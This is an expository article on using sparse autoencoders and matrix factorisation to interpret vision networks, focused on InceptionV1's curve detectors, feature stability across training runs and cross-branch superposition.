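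The fourth measure is the classifier's accuracy when the activation vector at every position is replaced with its reconstruction and the remaining layers run as usual. This tests whether the dictionary preserves the information the network uses to classify images. Even a small reconstruction error can greatly reduce accuracy if it falls in a direction that matters for the prediction.

The network's accuracy with the SAE's reconstruction in place should be compared with the accuracy of the intact network. Some researchers instead report the share of performance recovered relative to zeroing the whole layer, a very low baseline. By that measure, Gao and colleagues' largest SAE recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's performance, yet GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place was only about as good as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

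None of these measures tests whether a feature has a single meaning. An SAE with a feature for every possible direction would explain nothing, but Gao and colleagues note that it could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature per vector.

### Matrix factorisation before SAEs

Researchers were breaking convolutional activations into learned directions before SAEs became popular. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the older methods and SAEs solve the same problem under different constraints. Each method approximates a matrix A, with one activation vector per row, by a product ZD. The rows of D are the dictionary directions, and each row of Z contains the strengths of those directions for one activation vector.

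| Method | Strengths | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | one feature at strength 1, the rest at 0 | cluster averages |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | positive or negative, usually all non-zero | mutually perpendicular |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | non-negative | non-negative |
| SAE | non-negative, few non-zero, computed by an encoder | no restriction on sign or angle |

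k-means can't describe a position that contains two things except by giving the combination its own cluster, and it can't represent different strengths of the same thing. PCA finds the most accurate reconstruction for a given number of directions, but it can have no more directions than there are channels, and it forces them to be perpendicular even when the network's features overlap.

NMF suits activations taken after a ReLU because none of them are negative. PCA might learn a direction such as "more ear, less snout" and describe a snout by subtracting that direction from something else, whereas NMF can only add features together. If a channel is zero at some position, an exact reconstruction can't use any feature that writes to that channel there, because no other feature could cancel it. This encourages zeros in both the directions and the strengths without a separate sparsity penalty.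 A layer whose output can be negative needs a variant such as semi-NMF, which allows negative entries in the directions.

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) compared k-means, PCA and NMF in a framework called ICE. Like later work on SAEs, ICE treats every position of a feature map as a separate sample. But it learns one dictionary of 5 to 50 directions per class, so it compresses the channels instead of expanding them. When the reconstruction replaced the last feature map of a ResNet50, PCA preserved the classifier's predictions best, NMF came close and k-means was worst.

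PCA gave the most accurate reconstruction, but its directions were the hardest for people to interpret. Participants looked at a highlighted image region and chose which of five sets of examples showed the same concept. For the ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, they were right 74% of the time with NMF, 66% with k-means and 38% with PCA, compared with 20% for guessing. NMF's advantage over PCA was significant in all three of the study's settings, but its advantage over k-means was significant only for Inception-V3.

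*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) also applies NMF to one class at a time, but it uses random crops of images and averages the activations over each crop. For the class "chain saw", the results included directions for the engine and the blade, but also for human heads, jeans and tree trunks. If a direction is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that activate it most and factorises their activations in an earlier layer, which can separate the direction into simpler parts.

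SAEs have largely replaced these methods for building large dictionaries. They train on small batches, so the table of activations can have billions of rows, and one dictionary can cover all classes. In tests on four vision models, including the convolutional ConvNeXt, Fel, Lubana and colleagues found that SAEs reconstructed activations better than semi-NMF and convex NMF at the same sparsity. Researchers still use NMF to explain individual predictions. *FACE* (2025), for example, adds a term to the NMF objective that keeps the classifier's predictions on the reconstructed activations close to its original predictions.

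### Different runs, different dictionaries

Training the same SAE twice on the same data can produce considerably different dictionaries, even if only the random starting point changes. The NMF variants mostly avoid this problem. Fel, Lubana and colleagues measure the difference by pairing each direction in one dictionary with a direction in the other so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible. Identical directions have a similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones a similarity of 0.

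On DINOv2, a vision transformer, they report an average score of 0.54 for TopK and 0.71 for an L1 SAE, compared with about 0.93 for both NMF variants. They take a score of about 0.5 to mean that roughly half of the features recur and half are new. But the average can't establish this, because it would also be 0.5 if every direction had turned by 60 degrees.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, counted the features shared by SAEs that were trained with different random seeds. In an SAE with 131,000 features, trained on activations from the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than L1 SAEs did. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to decompose activations, but not a complete list of the features the network uses.

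Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more reassuring picture. The features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others differ individually, but they are concentrated in subspaces that do recur. For example, if activation vectors spread evenly in all directions within a plane, many sets of directions describe them equally well, and the starting point determines which set the SAE learns. (Block-sparse featurizers and group crosscoders give a feature several directions instead of one.)

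Neither Gorton nor Bozoukov reports retraining an SAE from a different seed. But Gorton found matching features for the double curve and its two parts in three SAEs with different penalties, which is some evidence that prominent features recur, though little evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

### Archetypal SAEs

Fel, Lubana and colleagues try to make dictionaries more stable by tying their directions to the data. In an *archetypal SAE* (A-SAE), every decoder direction is a weighted average of real activation vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Since averaging over millions of vectors is impractical, they first use k-means to reduce the data to 32,000 cluster centres. The relaxed version, RA-SAE, adds a small correction to each direction:

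$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

The rows of C are the cluster centres, which stay fixed. W contains the averaging weights and Λ contains the corrections, whose size can't exceed a limit δ. Training adjusts both W and Λ. The encoder can come from any SAE, and the experiments use TopK.

On DINOv2, RA-SAE raised the stability score from 0.54 to 0.93 and explained 89.3% of the variance, almost the same as TopK's 89.5%. Part of the gain may come from RA-SAE's directions resembling each other, which makes them easier to match between runs. The *stable rank* that Fel, Lubana and colleagues report implies that one shared axis accounts for 17% of the directions' total squared length in RA-SAE, compared with 0.7% in TopK.

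They also measured what they call *plausibility* on two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt. The classifier's final layer has one weight vector for each class. For each weight vector, they found the most similar dictionary direction, and they averaged these similarities over all classes.

| Network | Dictionary features | TopK | A-SAE | RA-SAE (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 512 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
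| ResNet50 | 32,000 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| ConvNeXt | 512 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| ConvNeXt | 32,000 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The archetypal versions do much better on ResNet50 at every size, but on ConvNeXt, RA-SAE with this δ needs a large dictionary to beat TopK. The test may also favour the archetypal versions, because a classifier's late layers tend to move images of the same class towards a common direction that the final weights can pick out. A cluster centre for that class may therefore already resemble its weight vector. Scoring the 32,000 centres on their own would show how much the SAE adds.

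In another test, Fel, Lubana and colleagues made twelve sets of synthetic images, each image a collage of four known objects, and trained dictionaries on the averaged activations with exactly as many features as there were kinds of object. They then measured how accurately the best single feature for each kind of object indicated whether it was present. On ResNet50, A-SAE reached 96%, compared with 82% for both TopK and L1 and 83% for PCA. The ordinary SAEs, TopK and L1, did fairly poorly, because each image contained only four of the 9 to 20 kinds of object in its set, and always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time. These dictionaries had at most 20 features, so the result may not carry over to dictionaries with thousands.

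## Curve detectors in InceptionV1 and the orientations that neurons leave out

The curve detectors are probably the best-understood neurons in InceptionV1. The Circuits researchers expected to study them for a week but spent months. They wanted a test case that might persuade people who doubted that networks contain meaningful features. Curves suited this purpose because they are only slightly more complex than edges, artificial ones are easy to draw, and the neurons are only a few layers away from the pixels. Researchers can also check an SAE against the resulting catalogue.

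### Ten neurons in mixed3b

InceptionV1 has curve-detecting neurons in four consecutive layers, from conv2d2 to mixed4a. The most closely studied are a family of ten in mixed3b. Each has a preferred orientation, and its response falls gradually to roughly zero as a curve rotates about 45 degrees away from that orientation. Orientation runs over a full 360 degrees because a curve, unlike a line, looks different when turned upside down. The curve neurons in mixed3a respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, but those in mixed3b don't.

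The Circuits researchers made four claims about this family of neurons. Curves themselves cause the neurons to fire, rather than something else that tends to accompany curves. The neurons respond to curves of any colour, brightness or texture, across a wide range of radii. They have no important second function. Together, they cover every orientation.

Feature visualisation supports the first and third claims. Images optimised to activate these neurons always contained curves, even when the optimisation also rewarded differences between the images. The same technique had shown that the polysemantic channel in mixed4e responds to cat faces and car fronts.

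The researchers focused on one neuron, mixed3b/n/379, when studying dataset examples. It fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and the number of cases falls exponentially as the activation rises. One researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves (more than 45 degrees off) and images without a curve. The images were drawn equally from different activation levels, and he sorted them without seeing their activations. The labels separated cleanly by activation. The strongest activations came from clear curves at the right orientation, weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated, and the most negative values before the ReLU from opposing curves.

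Strong activations, however, are a very small fraction of the cases where the neuron fires, and many of the weak cases had no visible curve. To address this, the researchers first weighted each case by the size of its activation, since larger activations have more influence on later layers. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output.

Second, they used *attribution*, which measures how much each input contributed to an activation. Before the ReLU, the activation of a neuron in mixed3b is a weighted sum of values from mixed3a, so multiplying each value by its weight gives its contribution. They then used feature visualisation to turn these contributions into pictures. The researcher who sorted the images had begun to see afterimages of curves and could no longer trust his own eyes on the subtle cases. The pictures showed that many of the images without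 a labelled curve contained a faint one. Many of the strongest examples for neuron 379 are clocks, but the pictures suggested that the neuron was responding to the clocks' curves, so it is unlikely to be a clock detector.

### Synthetic curves and the gaps between neurons

The researchers also drew their own curves, because photographs don't come labelled with the orientation and radius of the curves in them. They varied both properties in small steps, ran each drawing through the network and plotted a neuron's response as a heatmap. Neuroscientists use similar stimuli to study curve-sensitive cells in the brain.

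Simple drawings activated the neurons by up to 24 standard deviations above the average activation on photographs. The neurons responded to a wide range of radii but only a limited range of orientations. The range of orientations was wider for tight curves, since a tight arc contains more orientations than a nearly straight one. Filling in the shape or changing its colour made little difference. Sharp angles produced weaker responses, mainly when one side lined up with the preferred curve, and rounding the corner made the response stronger. The heatmaps had a ragged texture because barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the response by several standard deviations.

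A *tuning curve* plots a unit's response against one property of the stimulus. The researchers first made tuning curves for all ten neurons by rotating photographs. Each tuning curve had a bell-shaped bump around the neuron's preferred orientation, and as one neuron's response faded, another's rose. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) understood the family well enough to set the weights of a small network by hand, producing curve neurons that respond to synthetic curves much like the real ones.

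A *radial tuning curve* wraps the same plot around a circle. Direction from the centre shows the orientation of the stimulus and distance shows the strength of the response, so each neuron appears as a petal. Ten evenly spaced neurons would produce a petal every 36 degrees. The actual plot for mixed3b has two large gaps at the top and some smaller ones at the bottom, where no neuron in the family peaks.

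These gaps qualify the claim that the family covers every orientation. The Circuits researchers noticed them and gave a partial explanation. The layer also has "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two quite different orientations and help fill the gaps. The layer therefore does respond to curves in the gaps, but it has no single neuron that responds only to those curves.

### Gorton's missing detectors

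If superposition is the reason for the gaps, the missing detectors could exist as combinations of channels, and an SAE might find them. Gorton tested this with the 768-feature dictionary for the 5×5 branch of mixed3b. Earlier work had found that the curve neurons are concentrated in this branch, and Gorton thought features in such a small layer would probably be confined to the branch with the most useful filter size. Training used only activation vectors from ImageNet photographs, with no information about curves or orientations.

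Gorton then ran synthetic curves of many orientations and radii through InceptionV1, applied the SAE's encoder to the resulting activations, and recorded each feature's response. The paper shows heatmaps for the features and neurons side by side, along with radial tuning curves for both.

Some of the dictionary features closely match the known curve neurons. This is reassuring but weak evidence for the method, since a dictionary that copied the 96 channels would match them perfectly. More importantly, other features respond most strongly to orientations in the gaps. These are the missing curve detectors of the paper's title. Gorton says they fill "several" gaps, but the figure shows only some of these features, and the paper doesn't say how many there are in total.

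Like the Circuits researchers, Gorton reports responses in standard deviations to show how unusual strong activations are. This scale works well for comparing where two tuning curves peak, but less well for comparing their heights, because a neuron or feature that is rarely active has a small standard deviation. Suppose an activation is always either 0 or 1. If it is 1 in 10% of cases, that value is 3 standard deviations above the mean. If it is 1 in only 1% of cases, that value is about 10 standard deviations above the mean. Training pushes dictionary features to be sparse, so a feature's peak may be taller than a neuron's only because the feature fires less often.

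*Structuring Sparsity* repeats the comparison and also finds that dictionary features fill most of the gaps between neurons. Its plot labels them as TopK features, whereas Gorton used an L1 penalty, so they apparently come from a separately trained dictionary. If so, the result doesn't depend on one training run or one way of enforcing sparsity. But *Structuring Sparsity* interprets the new detectors differently from Gorton, treating both neurons and dictionary features as fragments of one continuous family of curves and attributing the large number of separate detectors to the SAE rather than the network.

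### How a mixture of channels can peak in a gap

Take two curve neurons, A and B, whose preferred orientations are 36 degrees apart. Suppose that each has a bell-shaped tuning curve

$$r(\theta) = e^{-(\theta-\theta_0)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

where θ₀ is the preferred orientation and σ, the width, is 20 degrees. The response is then 1 at the peak and has dropped to 0.08 at 45 degrees from it, which roughly fits the real neurons.

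As a curve rotates from neuron A's preferred orientation to neuron B's, the activation vector (A, B) moves from (1, 0.2) through (0.67, 0.67) to (0.2, 1). A dictionary direction that weights both neurons equally points at the middle of this path. The average of the two activations is 0.60 at either end and 0.67 halfway, so it peaks at an orientation that neither neuron prefers.

The encoder's threshold can make this peak much narrower. Suppose a dictionary feature adds the two channels, subtracts 1.2 and applies a ReLU. At the preferred orientations of A and B, the sum is just under 1.2, so the feature is off. Halfway between them, the sum is 1.33, so the feature is on. On a radial plot with responses rescaled to standard deviations, the feature would appear as a narrow petal between two broad ones.

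This feature was made by hand from two neurons, and it would pass the same test as Gorton's new detectors. A peak between two known neurons therefore doesn't show that the SAE has found a separate feature of the network. Such a detector could be an interpolation, a new way of reading information that the known curve neurons already carry.

The objection depends on the width of the gap, though. If A and B are 60 degrees apart, both respond weakly to curves halfway between them:

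| Distance between the neurons' peaks | Average at A's peak | Average halfway | Average at B's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36° | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 60° | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

In the wider gap, the average has two peaks with a dip between them, and no threshold can turn the dip into a peak. For bell curves of equal height and width, this happens when their centres are more than 2σ apart, which is 40 degrees in this example. A feature that peaks in the middle of a wider gap has to use other channels. For example, it could take a channel that responds to both the missing curve and an unrelated pattern, then subtract a channel that responds only to the unrelated pattern. The double-curve neurons are obvious candidates for the first channel. Such a feature would be closer to what the superposition hypothesis predicts than an average of its neighbours would be.

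The radial plot for the neurons has both large and small gaps, so the new detectors may include both interpolations between neighbouring curve neurons and features that draw on other channels. Gorton doesn't give the widths of the gaps or list the channels that the gap-filling features use. The easiest way to sort the features would be by their weights. A feature is an interpolation if nearly all of its weight falls on the two neighbouring curve neurons, but not if much of it falls on channels that nobody had previously connected with curves.

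### Would an SAE invent detectors between neurons?

An SAE may add a feature for an orientation even when later layers make no separate use of it, because doing so can lower the L1 penalty. For a curve halfway between A and B, a single direction between the two channels reproduces the vector with a lower L1 penalty than two separate directions, as in the earlier example of a snout and ear at the same position.

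Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, studied this effect in a toy setting. They trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points spread around a circle in a plane, where no point is special. Two coordinates can describe the whole circle, but the SAEs could keep reducing their loss slightly by dividing the circle into shorter arcs, each with its own feature. The loss levelled off only after dozens of features. A feature that fills a gap can therefore come from the training objective alone.

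But when Michaud and colleagues also varied the distance of the points from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs no longer divided up the data in this way, and extra features soon stopped helping. The hand-made feature suggests a likely reason. It is active over a range of 36 degrees, but if every activation doubles, more orientations exceed its fixed threshold of 1.2 and the range grows to almost 80 degrees. At A's preferred orientation, the feature then reaches 81% of its peak. A ReLU feature can only respond to a narrow arc if the strength of the input stays nearly constant.

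Curve responses in InceptionV1 vary widely in strength. The activations of neuron 379 range from barely positive to many standard deviations above the mean. The second toy setting is therefore more realistic in this respect, which weakens the case that Gorton's SAE produced the new detectors just to lower its loss, but doesn't rule it out. Michaud and colleagues, who include Gorton, leave open how SAEs behave on the continuous features of real networks.

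In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in language models and synthetic data. When a property such as temperature varies continuously, dictionary features often act as local detectors, each with a tuning curve over part of the range. Their positions along the range may again depend on the SAE's random starting weights.

One could test the curve features by training the SAE several times and recording the orientations at which the new detectors peak. Peaks at the same orientations in every run would reflect something about InceptionV1's activations. If the peaks vary between runs, the network still represents curves in the gaps between the neurons' orientations, but the SAE determines which particular detectors appear. Even consistent peaks would not prove that the network uses these detectors, because the fixed positions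 of the ten neurons could cause the SAE to place an interpolating feature at the same orientation every time.

### What the evidence covers

Gorton describes the paper as a "very early report" made up of examples. Gorton's sense is that they reflect a general trend, but the paper doesn't try to defend this systematically. For the curve detectors, this leaves open how many of the 768 features respond to curves, how many of those respond most strongly to orientations the neurons leave out, and how many of those orientations the features still miss.

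A large dictionary also makes a chance match more likely. This one has 768 features for the branch's 96 channels, and someone looking for a peak at a particular orientation can choose the best of them. Running the same search on 768 random mixtures of the channels, each with its own threshold, would show how often a convincing peak appears by chance. Gorton doesn't report such a baseline.

The new detectors have also been tested less than the neurons. The heatmaps and radial plots show that they respond to drawn curves over a range of radii and are selective for orientation. But the stimuli contain only curves, so even a feature with a perfect tuning curve could have a second function, such as responding to dog fur in photographs. The Circuits researchers ruled this out for neuron 379 using attribution and hundreds of blindly labelled images. Doing the same for two or three of the new detectors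 would make the comparison much fairer.

Training on only one branch is another weakness. Bozoukov reports that Gorton noticed significant superposition across branches and thought it better to train on the whole layer. If part of a gap-filling feature lies in the 3×3 branch, a dictionary trained on the 5×5 branch can't find that part. This is probably less of a problem for curves than for other features, since the known curve neurons are concentrated in the 5×5 branch, but the missing detectors may not be.

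### A test of whether the network uses them

All of these measurements concern what activates a feature. An interpolation can be an excellent detector of curves at its own orientation, so no set of curve stimuli can distinguish it from a feature that later layers use. Distinguishing them requires changing the activations in mixed3b and observing the effect on mixed4a.

A suitable experiment would take images of curves at a gap orientation, subtract the new feature's contribution (its activation times its decoder direction) from the activation vectors, and run the rest of the network as usual. For comparison, the experimenter would make changes of the same length along the average direction of the two neighbouring curve neurons, and along random mixtures of all ten. These comparisons are needed because any large enough change to mixed3b will disturb mixed4a, and Bhalla and colleagues warn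 that changing a single feature can push an activation vector away from anything the network normally produces. An effect therefore only counts if it is larger, or more specific to curves at the gap orientation, than the effect of these other changes.

If the new feature's direction is almost the same as the average of its neighbours, the first two changes will have almost the same effect, and the feature adds nothing to the list of neurons. If the directions differ, one can split the decoder direction into a part in the channels of the ten curve neurons and a remainder in the other channels. Removing only the remainder tests whether mixed4a depends on information about these curves that the ten neurons don't carry. The clearest positive result would be in a mixed4a channel that responds to a shape containing a curve at the gap orientation, such as the rim of a tilted cup. That channel would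 lose much of its response to the shape when the remainder is removed, while channels that rely on other curves would stay the same.

Nobody seems to have published this experiment. Gorton's evidence for the new detectors comes from their responses, without any intervention on the network. Bozoukov removes activation vectors in one layer and looks for the most affected vectors in the next, but only between layers from mixed4a onwards, where the features mostly concern animals. *Structuring Sparsity* uses its directions to steer an image generator, but for curves in InceptionV1 it only analyses how the activations change as a drawn curve rotates.

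## How neurons and dictionary features map onto each other

The missing curve detectors are features with no neuron of their own. Gorton also examined the reverse case, where a neuron exists but its meaning is unclear, by looking at which dictionary features use it.

### Reading the decoder in both directions

One can write an SAE's decoder as a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each dictionary feature. For the earlier example of a layer with two channels, the table would be:

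| | Snout | Ear | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Channel 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

A column shows which neurons a feature draws on, so the car feature uses both channels. A row shows which features a neuron helps to represent, so channel 1 takes part in snouts and cars. If D_ci is the entry for channel c and feature i, the row also divides up the neuron's activation at any position:

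$$x_c \approx b_c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, D_{ci}$$

Each term is one feature's contribution to the neuron. A feature with a large entry may contribute little overall if it is rarely active. Gorton ranks a neuron's features by weight, without accounting for how often they are active.

The encoder has a similar table, but its weights can differ, as they did for the earlier car detector. Gorton doesn't always specify which table a weight comes from. Bozoukov's SAEs have tied weights, so the two tables are the same.

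Some splitting is unavoidable in a large dictionary. At an expansion factor of 8, each neuron would appear in eight features on average even if every feature used only one neuron, and in more if features used several. Appearing in many features therefore isn't evidence that a neuron is polysemantic. The features also have to respond to different things, and the neuron has to respond to all of them.

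### Unclassified contrasts and furry boundaries

The Circuits researchers sorted the neurons of the early layers into families, but they couldn't categorise neuron 44 of conv2d1. In Gorton's dictionary, this neuron contributes to features for brightness gradients at various orientations, for colour contrast and for complex Gabor patterns. A *Gabor filter* detects an edge or stripe at a particular angle. The complex version is less sensitive to the exact position of the edge and to which side is darker. Neuron 44 is the most important neuron for one of the gradient features, conv2d1/f/196, which Gorton considers relatively monosemantic.

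This would explain why the neuron was hard to classify. But gradients, colour contrast and edges are more alike than cat faces and car fronts, since all three are changes in brightness or colour over a short distance. Neuron 44 might respond to local contrast in general, and a dictionary with four features per channel might divide that response into narrower ones. Looking at the next layer would help decide between these explanations. If some conv2d2 channels use the gradient features but not the colour features, the network makes use of the division.

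Neuron 376 of mixed3b was easier to interpret from the start. It responds to boundaries between objects, and more strongly when there is fur on one side. Gorton's dictionary divides it into two related features: a general boundary detector (mixed3b/f/95) and a special case that detects furry boundaries at the same orientation.

The neuron's activation can be divided between these two features in different ways. Suppose it is 0.6 at a plain boundary and 1 at a furry one. The general feature could contribute 0.6 at both, with the fur feature adding the remaining 0.4 at the furry one. Or the general feature could be active only at plain boundaries, and the fur feature could contribute the full 1 at furry ones. The "general" feature would then really be a detector for boundaries without fur. A sparsity penalty tends to favour this second arrangement because it needs only one active feature at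 a time, just as it favoured a combined snout-and-ear feature. Gorton doesn't report whether mixed3b/f/95 is active at furry boundaries, though the dataset examples for both features could show this.

### The double-curve neuron

Gorton's most detailed case is mixed3b/n/359, one of the double-curve neurons that the Circuits researchers had suspected of being polysemantic. Gorton found that the SAE represented it with three main features: a left curve, a right curve and another double curve. An SAE that separated the neuron's two meanings completely would need only two features, one for each curve.

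Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the SAE, and trained two more SAEs with higher L1 penalties to test this. As mentioned earlier, a higher penalty lowered the double-curve feature's maximum activation and raised those of the two single-curve features. Shrinkage alone can't explain this, because it would have lowered all three.

A small example shows how the penalty could cause this. Take three channels, of which the first is neuron 359, the second responds only to the left curve and the third only to the right curve. A left curve then produces the vector (1, 1, 0) and a right curve produces (1, 0, 1). The SAE can represent these vectors in several ways, depending on how much of neuron 359's activation it assigns to a separate double-curve feature. For a left curve, the options include:

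| Part of neuron 359's activation from the double-curve feature | Double-curve activation | Left-curve activation | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Half | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| None | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Activations here include the length of the decoder direction, as they do in Gorton's SAEs. All three options reproduce the vector exactly, but the last is the cheapest. A higher penalty pushes training harder towards it, so the double-curve feature weakens and the single-curve features grow, as Gorton observed. (In this idealised case any penalty would favour the last option, but with a low penalty the pull is weak, and training may stop before it gets there.)

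One interpretation is that the network has only two features here, which overlap in neuron 359. If so, the SAE with the lowest sparsity penalty mistakenly learned their shared part as a third feature, and a stronger penalty corrected this.

But the double-curve feature could also be real. The network might represent "a curve in either of these orientations" separately, because some later channel uses the presence of a curve but not its orientation. A left curve would then activate two real features, the left curve (0, 1, 0) and the double curve (1, 0, 0). These add up to (1, 1, 0), the same vector as before. The penalty would again favour merging them, and a higher penalty would hide a feature that the network uses.

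Training more SAEs on mixed3b with different penalties can't show which interpretation is right, because both predict the same activation vectors and the same change as the penalty rises. The weights into mixed4a could help. If every mixed4a channel that uses neuron 359 combines it with other neurons to pick out one orientation, the first interpretation is more likely. A mixed4a channel that relies on neuron 359 to respond equally to both curves would support the second.

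Gorton's comparison covers three SAEs, one at each penalty, so some of the variation between them could come from their random starting weights. It also uses maximum activations, which each depend on a single position in a single image, and an average would be more reliable. Gorton doesn't report how well each SAE reconstructs neuron 359. If the reconstruction error grew with the penalty, the SAEs may have discarded part of the neuron's response instead of moving it to the single-curve features.

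### Splitting a neuron without a dictionary

*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) argues that an SAE only approximates the original network and doesn't allow one to understand individual neurons. A neuron's row in the decoder table partly addresses the second objection, because it describes the neuron's activation as a sum of feature contributions. But that description is only as good as the SAE's reconstruction of the neuron. Reporting the variance explained separately for neurons 44, 376 and 359 would show how much of each neuron's activation the features account for.

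Other methods start from the neuron. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) clusters the images that excite a neuron and derives one direction in activation space from each cluster. It uses a late, 2,048-channel layer of Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1. For one neuron, the method finds separate directions for underwater scenes, such as coral, and for scuba divers. The images that project most strongly onto each direction show only one of these subjects, and feature visualisations for the directions are easier to recognise than the one for the neuron. However, coral and divers often appear in the same photographs, so this neuron might respond to underwater scenes in general. Most of the neurons examined were polysemantic to some degree.

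*PURE* (2024) separates a neuron's meanings by their causes. For each input, it works backwards through part of a ResNet to find the lower-level units that made the neuron activate. If a neuron responds to both dogs and mazes, the two kinds of input should activate it through different units, and the method treats each group of units as a separate feature. This uses information that an SAE on a single layer doesn't have, since activations can have different causes even when their vectors are hard to tell apart.

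According to *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, the features separated by circuit-based splitting are not part of the network, so standard tools such as feature visualisation are difficult or impossible to apply to them. The paper instead splits polysemantic channels within the network itself.

All three methods start with a neuron and break it into parts. They can explain why neuron 359 responds to two curves, but they are less suited to finding a feature that contributes a little to many neurons and dominates none. An SAE doesn't require choosing a neuron first, and can learn such a feature if the feature matters enough for reconstruction.

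### Do features stay within a branch?

A feature that draws on many neurons may also draw on more than one branch of an Inception layer. Gorton originally assumed this was uncommon, which is partly why the main mixed3a and mixed3b dictionaries cover only one branch each.

Findings about individual neurons made the assumption plausible. Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found that all 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b, including those for double curves, circles and spirals, are in the 5×5 branch, which has only 96 of the layer's 480 channels. If neurons were distributed at random, the probability of this would be less than 1 in 10²⁰. In mixed3a, all nine neurons that distinguish black-and-white from colour are in the 5×5 branch, which has 32 of the layer's 256 channels.

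Filter size alone doesn't explain these patterns. The 5×5 branch specialises in colour in mixed3a and in curves in mixed3b, although both layers work at the same scale and contain similar features. Voss and colleagues suggest a feedback loop during training, in which a branch's first stage learns features that are useful for its second stage, and the second stage learns whatever it can build from them. In mixed3b, the first stage of the 5×5 branch has just 32 channels, according to Szegedy and colleagues, and all 96 outputs of the branch depend on them. This makes it efficient for outputs that need similar inputs to share a branch.

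But these constraints apply only to how a layer computes its output. After the four branches are concatenated, the next layer's filters can combine channels from any of them, so a feature can span more than one branch.

After first publishing the paper, Gorton trained an SAE on all of mixed3b and measured how much of each feature was in the 5×5 branch. The measure sets the negative weights to zero and compares the norm of what remains in the branch with the norm over the whole layer:

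$$\text{share}_B(i) = \frac{\lVert d^{+}_{i,B}\rVert}{\lVert d^{+}_{i}\rVert}$$

Here d⁺ᵢ contains the positive weights of feature i, and d⁺ᵢ,B contains only those in branch B.

The most concentrated feature had a share of about 80%, and others were close to zero. Curve detectors were overrepresented among the features with high shares, which agrees with the results for single neurons. But no feature was entirely in the 5×5 branch, and Gorton now thinks many are best understood as spread across branches. In a correction to the paper, Gorton writes that "cross-branch superposition is much more significant than our intuition suggested".

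According to Gorton, this doesn't invalidate the features in the original paper, but dictionaries for a single branch will miss others. They may also merge features. If two features have the same weights in the 5×5 branch and differ only in the 3×3 branch, a dictionary for the 5×5 branch will learn a single feature with two meanings. The split of neuron 359 comes from a single-branch dictionary, so it would be worth checking whether the double-curve feature also appears in the dictionary for the whole layer.

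Like a polysemantic channel, a feature with weight in several branches doesn't by itself prove superposition. A decoder direction includes every channel that tends to be active with the feature. If curves in photographs often appear beside a particular texture, the curve feature will probably include some weight on texture channels in other branches, even if those channels don't help detect the curve.

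### What counts as a high share

A share is only meaningful compared with the share expected by chance, which depends on the norm. If the norm is the sum of the weights, a feature with equal weight on every channel of mixed3b has a share of 96/480, or 20%, in the 5×5 branch. If the norm is the Euclidean length, the share is the square root of that, or 45%. Neither Gorton nor Bozoukov specifies which norm they use.

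| Layer | Channels in the 5×5 branch | Even share, sum of weights | Even share, Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3b | 96 of 480 | 20% | 45% |
| mixed4a | 48 of 512 | 9% | 31% |
| mixed4b | 64 of 512 | 13% | 35% |
| mixed4c | 64 of 512 | 13% | 35% |
| mixed4d | 64 of 528 | 12% | 35% |
| mixed4e | 128 of 832 | 15% | 39% |
| mixed5b | 128 of 1,024 | 13% | 35% |

A share of 80% in mixed3b is high by either standard, but if features use only a few channels each, some will have extreme shares by chance. If each of 3,840 features had equal weight on five randomly chosen channels of mixed3b, about two dozen would have at least four of their five channels in the 5×5 branch, and about a third would have none in that branch. The range from zero to 80% is therefore weak evidence that branches specialise. The concentration of curve detectors at the high end is stronger evidence, although some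 of these features closely match known curve neurons and would be in the 5×5 branch for that reason alone.

### Animals, shapes and colours in the mixed4 layers

Bozoukov trained SAEs on the whole of each layer from mixed4a to mixed4e, and then looked at which kinds of feature are concentrated in which branch. In the 5×5 branches, Bozoukov reports the following:

- **mixed4a:** complex geometric shapes. Voss and colleagues had proposed the same specialisation from the neurons, but had no full classification of the layer to test it with.
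- **mixed4b:** animals in particular poses or places, such as facing left or on the right side of the picture.
- **mixed4c:** a mixture of pose features and more general animal features.
- **mixed4d and mixed4e:** features for particular species, including dog breeds. Features for animal parts in mixed4d also have much of their weight in this branch.

Colour features have much of their weight in the 1×1 branch of mixed4d. This makes sense because a 1×1 filter combines channels at a single position, and recognising a colour requires little information about the surroundings.

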